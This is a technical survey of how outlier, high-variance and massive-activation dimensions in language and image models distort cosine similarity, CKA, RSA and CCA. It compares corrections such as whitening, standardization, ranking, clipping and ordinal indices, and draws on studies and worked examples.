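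Some researchers rescale the similarity scores instead of changing the vectors. He, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, studied noun compounds such as "eager beaver" and used each model's similarity between compounds and random items as a new lower bound. They acknowledge that this does not directly address rogue dimensions. When all pairs share one baseline, rescaling spreads the scores out but keeps their order, so a model that rated "cat" as more similar to "car" than to "dog" would still do so.

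### Dependence on the basis

Standardization treats each coordinate separately, so its result depends on the axes. In the example, let a be the third ordinary coordinate and h the high-variance one. Replacing them with (a + h)/√2 and (h − a)/√2 rotates the space by 45 degrees and leaves every ordinary cosine unchanged. But both new coordinates have a variance of 200.5, and the standardized similarity between "cat" and "dog" falls from 0.63 to 0.38.

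Other rotations weaken standardization even more. For any set of embeddings, some rotation gives all coordinates the same variance. Standardization then divides every coordinate by the same number, so it has the same effect on cosine as mean subtraction, giving a cosine of −0.97 in the example. The results of deleting or ranking coordinates also depend on the axes. Mean subtraction and all-but-the-top are unaffected by the choice of axes because the mean and the principal components rotate with the data.

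Full whitening does not depend on them either. The dot product of two whitened embeddings is

(x − μ)ᵀ WᵀW (y − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − μ).

A rotation Q turns x − μ into Q(x − μ) and C⁻¹ into QC⁻¹Qᵀ. Since QᵀQ is the identity matrix, the rotations cancel and the cosine stays at 0.36. By the same formula, every W with WᵀW = C⁻¹ gives the same cosines, as long as all d coordinates are kept. Ono and colleagues chose a version called ZCA because it moves the embeddings as little as possible, while Su and colleagues used one that leaves them in principal-component coordinates.

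Su and colleagues justify whitening on the grounds that the usual formula for cosine gives the true angle only if the coordinates refer to perpendicular axes of equal length. They take uneven variance as a sign that a model's coordinates don't meet this condition, and call this a heuristic hypothesis. The hypothesis is open to doubt, since a direction might have high variance simply because texts differ most along it.

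Standardization does depend on the choice of axes, but transformer outliers are basis-aligned, so the model's own coordinates suit it well. Consistent with this, Parupudi found that the improvement of other measures over cosine similarity correlated at 0.94 with the first principal component's share of the variance and at 0.95 with the largest single coordinate's share. In Qwen3-8B, standardization would even out the variance only if the two dominant components lie close to single coordinates, which anyone with the hidden states can check.

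### Agreement with human judgments

Researchers usually test a correction by checking whether it makes similarity scores agree better with human ratings. For older word vectors the gains were modest. Mu and Viswanath tested all-but-the-top on seven sets of rated word pairs, and Zhelezniak and colleagues tested ranking on several of the same sets. The two methods gave similar results on GloVe. On SimLex-999 (999 pairs), all-but-the-top raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.41 to 0.45, and ranking raised it to 0.46. On RG65 (only 65 pairs), both methods lowered it. Word2Vec gained about 0.01 on SimLex-999 from all-but-the-top and nothing from ranking, as expected for vectors with few outliers.

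Timkey and van Schijndel ran the same test on BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They used four sets of rated word pairs (RG65, WS353, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500), with 1,894 words and 4,577 pairs in all. The ratings are for words without context, so they averaged each word's hidden states over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. They then compared the original embeddings with four corrected versions: mean subtraction alone, standardization, all-but-the-top with D = 7, and ranking. Each layer's score is the average correlation over the four sets, so RG65 counts as much as SimVerb-3500, which has thousands more pairs.

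Standardization worked best, improving agreement in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. BERT's embedding layer had little to correct, since cosines computed without its most dominant coordinate explain 99.9% of the variation in the originals. By layer 2 that share is only 58%, so a lack of outliers cannot explain the exception beyond the first layer or two. Ranking helped in every layer of every model, but often less than standardization or all-but-the-top, probably because it limits the outliers without removing offsets in the other coordinates.

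Mean subtraction helped substantially in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. The rogue dimensions in those layers have exceptionally high variance as well as large means. Subtracting the mean lowered the average cosine, but one to three dimensions still determined which pairs scored higher, as in the example with "cat" and "car".

All-but-the-top failed in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2, probably for different reasons. In RoBERTa's last layer, two coordinates account for about 92% of the average cosine, so the seven components that the method removed contain more than the outliers. Removing only the first component gave better agreement than removing all seven, which suggests that some of the other six distinguish between words.

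That explanation does not work for GPT-2, where no choice of D helped significantly. Timkey and van Schijndel give no cause. Principal components computed over all tokens may mostly reflect the extreme values at first tokens and full stops, while averaged word vectors differ along other directions. Another possible cause is that the published algorithm projects uncentered vectors, which would leave a large constant in this layer if they followed it exactly. The problem is probably not GPT-2 itself, because when Parupudi fitted ten components to the sentence embeddings he was comparing and removed them, the advantage of other measures over cosine in GPT-2 fell from 0.148 to 0.016.

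### Are late layers degraded?

Timkey and van Schijndel concluded from these results that the late layers of language models still contain general information about meaning, but a few rogue dimensions keep cosine similarity from reflecting it. After correction, similarities from the late layers matched human ratings as well as those from the middle layers did, or better. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) had earlier found that similarities from the final layers of the same four models had little or no correlation with human ratings. A common interpretation had been that late layers specialize in predicting words and lose general information about meaning.

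This conclusion is well supported for word meaning, because standardization only shifts and rescales coordinates and cannot add information about which words people consider similar. But it does not explain all the evidence that late layers are weaker. Liu and colleagues (2019) found that BERT's middle layers outperformed its last ones on language-understanding tasks, which did not rely on cosine similarity. Averaging over hundreds of sentences also removes most of what is specific to any one of them, so the test shows little about how late layers represent a word in context.

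### Whitening words and sentences

Ono and colleagues directly compare embeddings before and after whitening. They took final-layer embeddings from the transformers and estimated the mean and covariance from Wikipedia text. The table gives correlations with human ratings for two sets of word pairs and for STS-B, a set of sentence pairs. SimCSE-BERT is BERT with extra training that spreads sentence embeddings apart and makes cosine similarity meaningful.

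| Model | WordSim-353 (words) | SimLex-999 (words) | STS-B (sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.263 → 0.620 | 0.097 → 0.411 | 0.428 → 0.596 |
| RoBERTa | 0.446 → 0.559 | 0.266 → 0.457 | 0.650 → 0.648 |
| BERT | 0.560 → 0.658 | 0.412 → 0.465 | 0.633 → 0.578 |
| Word2Vec | 0.686 → 0.661 | 0.441 → 0.469 | 0.707 → 0.684 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.718 → 0.734 | 0.536 → 0.545 | 0.840 → 0.786 |

GPT-2, the most anisotropic of these models, gained the most. The gains were much more consistent for words than for sentences, where whitening clearly helped only GPT-2 among the five models. Ono and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia may be a poor match for the SimCSE models' training data.

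The choice of corpus affects how well whitening works. Su and colleagues whitened embeddings from BERT and Sentence-BERT (a BERT fine-tuned to compare sentences), each in two sizes. They estimated the statistics once from the test set's own sentences, without labels, and once from a separate collection of sentence pairs. On STS-B, the test set's statistics gave better results for all four models. They raised the smaller BERT's correlation from 0.590 to 0.713, while statistics from the separate collection raised it to 0.682.

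On SICK-R, another set of sentence pairs, the order reversed, and all four models scored higher with statistics from the separate collection than with the test set's own. The smaller BERT's score fell from 0.638 to 0.606 with the test set's statistics but barely changed, to 0.636, with the separate collection's. A plausible explanation for the losses, which Su and colleagues did not test, is that the main directions of variance in a narrow test set may capture the differences that people rate, and whitening would then shrink those differences.

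A correction can also reverse a finding. Ono and colleagues applied whitening to a standard test of social bias, which uses cosine to compare how close two groups of words are to pleasant and unpleasant words. Of 70 combinations of model and test, 12 lost statistical significance after whitening and 10 gained it. In uncorrected GPT-2 embeddings, weapons were closer to pleasant words than musical instruments were, with an effect size of −0.87. After whitening, the effect was 1.05 in the expected direction. Human associations with instruments and weapons are well established, which favors the corrected result. Most social biases have no such benchmark, so a changed score alone does not show which version is right.

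### Matching sentences across languages

Hämmerl and colleagues tested corrections on a harder task, finding a sentence's English translation using only cosine similarity. They averaged each sentence's hidden states in layer 8 of XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, and measured accuracy across 36 languages.

| Version of XLM-R | Average cosine | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 | 50.4% |
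| 18 coordinates set to zero | 0.47 | 60.1% |
| Cluster-based removal | about 0 | 69.0% |
| Whitening | about 0 | 70.0% |

Cluster-based removal groups the embeddings, subtracts each group's own mean, and then removes twelve leading components within each group.

Coordinate 588 contributes 0.77 of the original average cosine of 0.92, yet setting it to zero raised accuracy by less than three percentage points, as one would expect of a mean offset. Methods that act on the whole space produced larger gains. Hämmerl and colleagues did not test mean subtraction or standardization alone, so it is unclear how much of whitening's 20-point gain required the full covariance matrix. They also fitted both transforms to the test sentences, so a fixed transform from another corpus might do less well.

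A version of XLM-R trained on translated sentence pairs reached 85.2% without any adjustment, which was higher than any correction achieved without that training. Whitening raised this to 87.4%, but it lowered the model's agreement with human similarity ratings on all four cross-lingual sets.

### Embeddings from large language models

Parupudi (2026) extends these tests to models with seven billion parameters and directly compares ranking the coordinates with removing principal components. In the nine encoders with concentrated variance, which include Qwen2.5-7B, cosine similarity had an average correlation of 0.324 with the labels. Ranking raised this to about 0.377, removing one component to 0.364, and removing ten to 0.417. Ranking is therefore a reasonable choice when no corpus is available for estimating the components, but removing ten components worked better. Timkey and van Schijndel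 found the same order in most layers of the older models.

Canberra distance performed almost as well as ranking, with a gain of 0.051 over cosine. It divides the difference in each coordinate by the sum of the two absolute values, so a large coordinate cannot dominate. Like ranking, it requires no estimates from a corpus.

Model size did not predict which encoders benefited from replacing cosine. The best alternative gained 0.067 over cosine in Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.004 in SFR-Embedding-Mistral, an equally large model trained to produce embeddings for comparison by cosine. Such training usually spreads the variance out, but E5-Mistral had similar training and its variance is still concentrated enough for other measures to outperform cosine.

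Removing components can also leave useful information in place. Holmström and colleagues removed the two leading components of sentence embeddings in a middle layer of Qwen3-8B. The remaining space was far more even, and classifiers showed that it held most of the information about a sentence's language. The discarded directions may still matter for other tasks, since agreement with similarity ratings measures only one use of an embedding.

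## Why CKA and RSA weight high-variance dimensions so heavily

Cosine similarity can compare two hidden states from the same layer, but not hidden states from different models, because coordinate 5 in one model has no connection to coordinate 5 in the other, and the models may have different numbers of coordinates. Researchers therefore run both models on the same inputs and check whether inputs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other, usually with centered kernel alignment (CKA) or representational similarity analysis (RSA). Both methods start from dot products or distances between the inputs' hidden states, so a few high-variance dimensions can determine the result.

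### Linear CKA in terms of variances

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. Let X be a table of activations with one row per input and one column per coordinate, after subtracting each column's mean. Y is the same kind of table for the other representation. The matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of inputs in the first representation, and YYᵀ contains those in the second. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between these two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers. It simplifies to

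CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating either representation or multiplying it by a constant has no effect.

Kornblith and colleagues also rewrote the score in terms of principal components. Let λᵢ be the variance of X's i-th component, μⱼ the variance of Y's j-th, and rᵢⱼ the correlation between the two across inputs. Then

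CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ rᵢⱼ² / √(Σ λᵢ² · Σ μⱼ²),

where the sum in the numerator covers every pair of components. Each pair counts in proportion to the product of its variances. A component that has variance 100 in both representations therefore adds 10,000 to the numerator, while a shared component of variance 1 adds 1.

CKA centers each column, which removes mean offsets but not high variance or spikes. In the six-token table at the start, the massive-activation column has about 167 times the variance of the high-variance column, so it has about 28,000 times the weight in CKA. With spikes this large, a few inputs determine the score.

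### One example, three answers

Suppose two representations have 100 uncorrelated components each. They share one component of variance 100. The other 99 have variance 1 and are unrelated between the two representations. The shared component holds 100/199 of the variance, or about half, but

CKA = 100² / (100² + 99) = 0.99.

Normalized Bures similarity gives a different answer. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, write it in a form that resembles CKA:

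NBS = ‖XᵀY‖∗ / √(‖XXᵀ‖∗ ‖YYᵀ‖∗),

where ‖M‖∗ is the sum of M's singular values. The singular values of XᵀY measure how strongly the two representations vary together along matched pairs of directions. CKA's numerator adds up their squares, and the Bures numerator adds up the values themselves. In the example the Bures score is 100/199, or 0.50.

Standardization changes the answer again. If the components are coordinates, all 100 then have a variance of 1, and CKA falls to 1/100.

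| Score | Value | Question it answers here |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | Do the same pairs of inputs lie far apart in both? |
| Normalized Bures similarity | 0.50 | How much of the variance do the two share? |
| CKA after standardization | 0.01 | How many of the coordinates match? |

For normally distributed data, CKA equals the correlation between squared distances in the two representations across random pairs of inputs. The shared component supplies only half of the average squared distance but 99% of the variation from pair to pair. CKA is therefore the right choice for checking whether the large-scale layout is the same, but a poor one for checking whether two models have learned the same features, since 99 out of 100 could be different even when the score is high. The standardized score is better for that second purpose, but it treats every coordinate as equally informative,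 including any that contain only noise.

These values assume a very large number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, chance correlations among the unrelated components raise the standardized CKA from 0.01 to about 0.10 and the Bures score from 0.50 to about 0.63. Ordinary CKA stays at 0.99 because the large component outweighs the chance correlations too. A researcher who corrects for an outlier may therefore need more inputs, or one of the debiased versions of CKA that *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) discusses.

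Real models can be more extreme than the example. If two representations agree only on a component that holds a share w of the variance in each, the Bures score is w and CKA is at least w²/(w² + (1 − w)²). PC1 holds 70% of the variance in the middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, which would give a CKA of at least 0.84. In GPT-2 it holds 97%, which would give a CKA of at least 0.999.

Even a coordinate with a modest share of the variance can strongly affect CKA. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest single coordinate holds about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. If the other 91% were spread evenly across 4,095 coordinates, two models that shared only the largest coordinate would have a CKA of about 0.98. Real variances are less even, so the actual effect would be smaller.

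### Replacing one component with noise

Cloos and colleagues proved how much each score depends on a single component. They took a dataset, replaced its k-th principal component with random noise of the same variance, and compared the result with the original. All the other components still match perfectly. The noise is almost uncorrelated with everything when there are many inputs, so the k-th term drops out of the numerator:

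CKA ≈ Σᵢ≠ₖ λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ², and NBS ≈ Σᵢ≠ₖ λᵢ / Σᵢ λᵢ.

Replacing a component lowers CKA in proportion to the square of the component's variance, and lowers Bures similarity in proportion to the variance itself. In the example above, replacing one of the small components would lower CKA by 0.0001 and the Bures score by 0.005. Replacing the large one would lower CKA by 0.99 but the Bures score by only 0.50.

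In electrode recordings from five experiments with monkeys, the measured scores closely followed the curves that the formulas predict. The recordings covered visual, frontal and motor areas of the brain. The proof depends only on the variances, so it also applies to transformer hidden states, although the recordings did not test it on transformer outliers.

In a second experiment, Cloos and colleagues tested what a high score guarantees by adjusting random noise step by step to maximize its similarity to a neural dataset. When they maximized CKA, the noise matched the first principal component early, but matched the low-variance components only once the score was close to 1. With recordings from the frontal eye field, which helps control eye movements, they decoded the monkey's task less accurately from the optimized data than from the real data, even when CKA was near its maximum.

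Angular Procrustes similarity, which is 1 − (2/π) arccos(NBS), captured the low-variance components much sooner. On the same recordings, a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA, but not vice versa. Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that the order in which components appeared may depend partly on the optimization method. The noise-replacement test does not depend on that method.

### CCA and the opposite mistake

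Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) removes the variances from the formula altogether. For representations with p₁ and p₂ components, where p₁ is the smaller number, the version closest to CKA is

R²(CCA) = Σ rᵢⱼ² / p₁.

When the two representations have equal width, this equals their CKA after whitening. In the example it gives 0.01, the same value as standardization, because the components are uncorrelated.

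An outlier dimension can't dominate CCA by its size, but a direction of pure noise counts as much as the most important one. CCA also needs far more inputs than there are coordinates. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score with CCA's invariance gives the same result for all full-rank representations at least as wide as the number of inputs. With 4,096 coordinates and 4,000 inputs, CCA would give any two full-rank representations a perfect similarity score.

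Kornblith et al. (2019) argued that a similarity score should keep the variances because networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components. To test this, they trained ten convolutional image networks with the same design and used each score to match layers between networks. Linear CKA picked the correct layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and two versions of CCA 1.4% and 10.6%.

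This is strong evidence for image networks but weaker evidence for language models. In the same paper, every score did better than chance at matching transformer layers, and the version of CCA above did slightly better than linear CKA. The argument for variance weighting depends on large components reflecting what a network has learned about its inputs, but a transformer's largest component may instead reflect which token comes first.

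A compromise called SVCCA keeps just enough of the largest principal components to explain a set share of the variance, such as 99%, and then applies CCA to them. This fails when there is an extreme outlier. In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 alone holds 99.9% of the variance, so SVCCA would keep only that component.

### How outliers enter RSA

RSA comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain regions with each other and with models. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes it as two stages. The first computes a similarity or distance between every pair of inputs, separately in each representation. The second compares the two lists of results, usually by correlation:

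RSA = corr(D(X), D(Y)),

where D(X) lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in X. Common choices of distance are Euclidean distance, 1 minus the cosine, and 1 minus the Pearson correlation of the two inputs' activations.

Of these three distances, only Euclidean distance cancels a mean offset. Pearson correlation subtracts the mean over each input's coordinates, so a coordinate that is large on every input still stands out. The second stage removes part of this distortion, because a correlation does not depend on the average level of the distances, but variation in the large coordinate still affects the result. A high-variance dimension dominates all three distances unless the researcher rescales or deletes it first.

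Some researchers use a rank (Spearman) correlation at the second stage to guard against extreme values. This comes too late for a high-variance dimension, as the words "cat", "dog" and "car" from the earlier example show:

| Pair | Squared distance, ordinary coordinates | Squared distance, all coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 2 | 1,602 |
| cat and car | 22 | 26 |
| dog and car | 24 | 1,628 |

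Ranking the distances turns 26, 1,602 and 1,628 into 1, 2 and 3, but the order is still wrong because the high-variance coordinate has made "car" the nearest neighbor of "cat". In the example with 100 components, a rank correlation between the two sets of distances would still be about 0.9, although the representations share only one component. Ranks help more when the outlier affects only a few inputs, because they limit the influence of a few huge distances.

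RSA and CKA are closely related. The squared distance between inputs i and j is

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = ‖xᵢ‖² + ‖xⱼ‖² − 2 xᵢ·xⱼ.

Subtracting the row and column means from the table of squared distances removes the first two terms and leaves −2 times the centered dot products. The cosine similarity between two tables centered this way is therefore linear CKA. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, use this equivalence to apply their CKA results to centered RSA. Cloos and colleagues were able to construct data that score high on one measure and low on the other when the distance tables are not centered.

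CKA and RSA can agree much better than that on real data. *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) compared brain scans of eight people who viewed thousands of photographs of natural scenes. The study used RSA with Pearson distances to measure how similarly each brain region responded in different people, then repeated the analysis with CKA. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.91 across regions. Switching from Pearson to Spearman at the second stage of RSA barely changed the scores (correlation 0.99).

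CKA did give higher scores than RSA to the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, which responds to people and animals, and lower scores to the early visual cortex. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla attribute this to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components. This fits their finding that removing the leading component that people shared reduced RSA by 30.4% in the lateral region but by only 8.0% in the early visual cortex. However, they did not test the explanation directly, and their versions of CKA and RSA also differ in the first stage. The close agreement may not carry over to language models, where a single component can hold nearly all the variance.

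A correction for RSA must therefore come before the distances are computed, and some studies clip large activations at that point. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which argues that different models are converging on similar representations, found only a very weak trend with CKA and instead used the overlap between nearest neighbors, which also depends on distances. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), a reexamination of that work, describes limiting activations to a 95th-percentile threshold before finding the neighbors. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) sets one threshold per model by taking the 95th percentile of absolute coordinate values for each input and averaging over inputs.

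Clipping at a shared threshold limits every form of outlier, but it can erase the variation in a coordinate that always exceeds the threshold. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* instead clips the five highest-variance coordinates, each at three of its own standard deviations. This shrinks rare spikes but hardly changes a coordinate that varies widely on all tokens.

### Variance and computational role

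Weighting by variance would be reasonable if networks gave more variance to the features that matter more. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this by training small networks on tasks whose correct computation they knew. In one experiment, a network received 32 binary inputs and had to output two features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, and each determined exactly one output.

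*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature nevertheless accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, while the hard feature accounted for around 5%. Because a binary feature varies along a single direction, a tenfold difference in variance between the two features becomes a hundredfold difference in their contributions to CKA.

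The 2024 study also confirmed that the network used both directions. Moving the activations along the hard feature's direction flipped the network's answer about that feature without changing its answer about the easy one, and this took a smaller push than flipping the easy feature's answer did. When the researchers kept only the top two principal components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly but was at chance on the hard one.

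RSA reflected the variances rather than the computations. Two networks that each computed odd-or-even features looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. Results were similar with Euclidean and cosine distances. In the 2025 paper, a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature.

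Variance weighting is not the only reason two networks with the same task can look dissimilar. Networks can compute an odd-or-even feature in several ways that no linear transformation converts into one another, so their internal representations may really differ, and giving all directions equal weight would not make them look alike. The bias toward easy features also has exceptions, as some image networks gave more variance to shape than to color, although color was easier to learn.

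A network's variances can change without any change in what it computes. Suppose we replace one unit with ten identical copies and divide the outgoing weights by ten. The output stays the same, but the direction the copies share has ten times the variance of the original unit and a hundred times its weight in CKA. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that two networks can be equivalent in function without having a linear CKA of 1.

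*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that training language models to have a low CKA with each other lowered the score, but the models' outputs remained very similar. Training could produce this result by changing a few large components that have little effect on the output.

High-variance components can still be informative. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, measured CKA between each layer and its neighbors in five chat models, using only the last token of each input. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the score rose and fell with the agreement between the layers' top three components. The first component hardly changed from layer to layer, so most of the change came from the second and third. Agreement between the top ten components did not show the same pattern.

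Undoing later fine-tuning did the most harm in the layers with the lowest CKA. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the rank correlation between CKA and that harm was between −0.84 and −0.88 on five datasets. The large components were therefore useful for finding these layers, although CKA could have missed a change confined to the smaller components. Using the last token kept any massive activation on the first token out of the comparison.

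## When a few inputs decide the similarity score

A similarity score also depends on which inputs the researcher includes. In a table of activations with one row per input and one column per coordinate, a mean offset or a high-variance dimension makes one column stand out. A massive activation makes a few rows stand out as well, because only a few inputs have it. Those inputs can determine the direction of PC1 and therefore almost the entire score.

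Suppose a representation of 1,000 inputs has 100 uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, plus an extra coordinate that is 300 on ten inputs and 0 on the rest. The extra coordinate has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 300² = 891, or 90% of the total. Two such representations have a linear CKA of 0.9999 if their extra coordinates are nonzero on the same ten inputs, even when their other coordinates are unrelated. If the extra coordinates are nonzero on different inputs, the CKA is about 0.0005, even when the other 100 coordinates are identical.

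Leaving out the spiking inputs reverses both results. The unrelated pair's score falls to about 0.09, no more than chance would produce, and the identical pair's score rises to 1.

### Block structure in image networks

It took two studies to explain a real case like this. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained image networks called ResNets in many widths and depths. They computed linear CKA between every pair of layers in each network and plotted the scores as a heatmap. In wide or deep networks, the heatmap showed a large bright square, which they called the block structure. It meant that many consecutive layers had nearly identical representations. The block structure depended on a network's size relative to its training data, so narrower networks also developed it when trained on fewer images.

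The first principal component (PC1) explained most of the variance in the layers of a block, so it dominated the CKA scores between those layers. Removing it from the activations nearly eliminated the block. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the same design from two random seeds, both networks had a block, but the two blocks were very dissimilar. It was unclear why a component that was so stable across the layers of one network differed so much between networks.

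In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) measured how far each image lay along PC1. Most images had small values, but a separate group had values orders of magnitude above the median. The same images stood out in every layer of the block, where their activations were unusually large. In networks without a block, the values formed a single group, and the most extreme images changed from layer to layer.

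They then recomputed CKA without these dominant images. In all three training runs of a 164-layer ResNet, leaving out the top 10% of images eliminated the block and greatly reduced PC1's share of the variance. In one run, leaving out the top 1% was enough. The networks had not changed, so the block in the heatmap came entirely from how a minority of test images affected the score.

The dominant images also explained why the blocks differed between seeds. They had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another with the same design. To test whether color was responsible, Nguyen and colleagues filled a whole image with the top-left pixel of a dominant image. Solid blue activated the first network even more strongly than the original photograph did, while solid white had much less effect. The second network showed the opposite pattern, and solid green did little in either.

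The low CKA between seeds is therefore like the example above in which different inputs spike. It shows that the two networks respond most strongly to different images, but provides little information about how they represent the other images.

CKA can also use cosines or a function of distance instead of dot products, but switching to these did not solve the problem. Cosines don't depend on the size of the activations, yet they still separated the dominant images from the others because the dominant images' activations point in a distinct direction. Blocks were strongest with dot products, and wherever they appeared, leaving out the dominant images removed them.

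Networks do not seem to need this dominance. Nguyen and colleagues added a training penalty for any layer where PC1 explained more than 20% of the variance. The blocks disappeared, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. In a 224-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, it rose from 74.0% to 75.2%. Networks trained with the penalty were also more similar across seeds. This suggests that dominant images had obscured some shared structure, although the penalty may also have changed what the networks learned.

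The study covered large networks trained on fairly small image collections and left language models to later work. Massive activations would probably make CKA between language models too high, whereas it was too low between ResNets that responded most strongly to different colors. These activations tend to occur at the first token and the first full stop, so two models given the same text would often have them on the same tokens.

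### Moving one point among thousands

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how far a few inputs can lower CKA. They start with one set of centered hidden states and make a copy in which some points stay where they are and all the others move a distance c in one direction. If ρ is the share of points that stay, then as c grows, the linear CKA between original and copy approaches

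ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/L² · √D,

where m is the mean of the points that stay and L² is the average squared length of all points in the original. D is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which estimates how many dimensions the data effectively fill. (IsoScore, before rescaling, is D divided by the number of dimensions.)

CKA subtracts the mean, so moving every point but one has the same effect as moving that one point the opposite way. For a single outlier of typical length among n inputs, the limit is therefore √D/(n − 1). With 10,000 inputs and D = 100, CKA would fall to 0.001 even though 9,999 points are identical in the two sets.

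The formula gives the limit as the point moves infinitely far away, but CKA can fall a lot at finite distances. In this example, it falls to about 0.7 when the point has moved 32 times the typical length L, and to about 0.16 at 78 times. Massive activations can be this large, since a spike of 2,500 is about 78 times as long as the other 4,095 coordinates of a hidden state combined if each has a variance of 0.25.

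Davari and colleagues confirmed the effect on the last hidden layer of a small image network, using 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. Moving one image's representation far enough brought CKA close to zero, though they acknowledge that the distance was large. In another test, they moved a whole category's representations away from the others without crossing the boundaries between categories. CKA again dropped to about zero, even though one linear classifier could sort the representations with over 90% accuracy both before and after the move.

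The single-image result is the more serious criticism of CKA. Moving a whole category changes the overall layout of the data, which CKA is supposed to detect, but a score that depends on one input in 10,000 is harder to defend.

They also trained networks to produce the CKA heatmaps they chose while keeping the outputs close to the original ones. A network with 85.9% accuracy kept at least 85.4% whether they made all its layers look alike or look different. With target heatmaps depicting a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword, accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%. They also removed the patterns typical of wide networks, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

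Training led one of the networks to the outlier method, although nobody had specified how the networks should change their scores. This network's layers all had to look alike, and a plot of its last hidden layer showed that training had pushed part of one category far away from everything else.

These experiments show that a CKA heatmap is weak evidence about how a network behaves, but they don't show that ordinary training produces such extreme mismatches. Davari and colleagues say that some of the changes they studied may never occur in many applications. They recommend using several similarity measures together and do not advise abandoning CKA.

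### Measures that limit the influence of each input

Leaving out dominant inputs works if a researcher can identify them, and a histogram of the inputs' positions along PC1 is a simple way to look for them. Other methods keep every input but limit how much each can affect the score.

Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, measure similarity using only the order of distances between inputs. Their Triplet Similarity Index (TSI) takes three inputs i, j and k and checks whether both representations agree on which of j and k is closer to i. The score is the share of all triples on which they agree. The Quadruplet Similarity Index (QSI) takes four inputs and checks whether both representations agree on whether i and j are closer together than k and l. Unrelated representations score about 0.5 on either index, however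 many inputs or dimensions there are.

An outlier can affect only the comparisons that include it. If u of n inputs are the same in both representations, TSI is at least about (u/n)³ and QSI at least about (u/n)⁴. With 2% of the inputs changed, TSI is therefore still at least about 0.94 and QSI at least about 0.92. The indices also take little computation to estimate, since about 18,400 random triples are enough to estimate TSI to within 0.01 with 95% probability, whatever the size of the dataset.

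Soares and colleagues tested these limits on 1,000 artificial points in 50 dimensions and on a vision transformer's representations of 10,000 images. They moved 2% of the points in random directions by increasing distances. TSI and QSI stayed close to their lower limits, while CKA fell almost to zero.

Mutual nearest neighbors, a measure that should also resist outliers, fell almost to zero too. It finds each input's k nearest neighbors in both representations and averages the overlap:

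(1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two sets of neighbors of input i. Moving one point should affect only its own neighbors and the few lists that it enters or leaves. But the version in this test defined the nearest inputs as those with the largest dot products, and a very long vector has a large positive dot product with about half of all other vectors. With 20 outliers among 1,000 points, about ten would rank near the top of a typical point's list, enough to fill it when k = 10.

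The overlap stayed near 1 with Euclidean distance, so the dot product caused the problem, not the use of neighbors. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* avoids this problem by scaling every vector to length 1 before taking dot products.

Neighbor overlap can also miss the movement of an entire cluster, because each point keeps the same neighbors. It also depends on the ratio of k to n. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, an image model and a language model had an overlap of 0.135 with k = 10 and 1,024 image-caption pairs, but only 0.008 with 15 million pairs. The overlap was stable when k grew in proportion to n. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes at least part of the drop to scale, since the ten nearest neighbors among millions of inputs are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand. Scores from datasets of different sizes are therefore not comparable unless k/n is the same.

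A third approach is to clip values at a threshold. The later studies use the 95th-percentile threshold from the appendix of *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. This clips about 200 of the 4,096 values in a typical hidden state, so it affects many ordinary values as well as the outliers.

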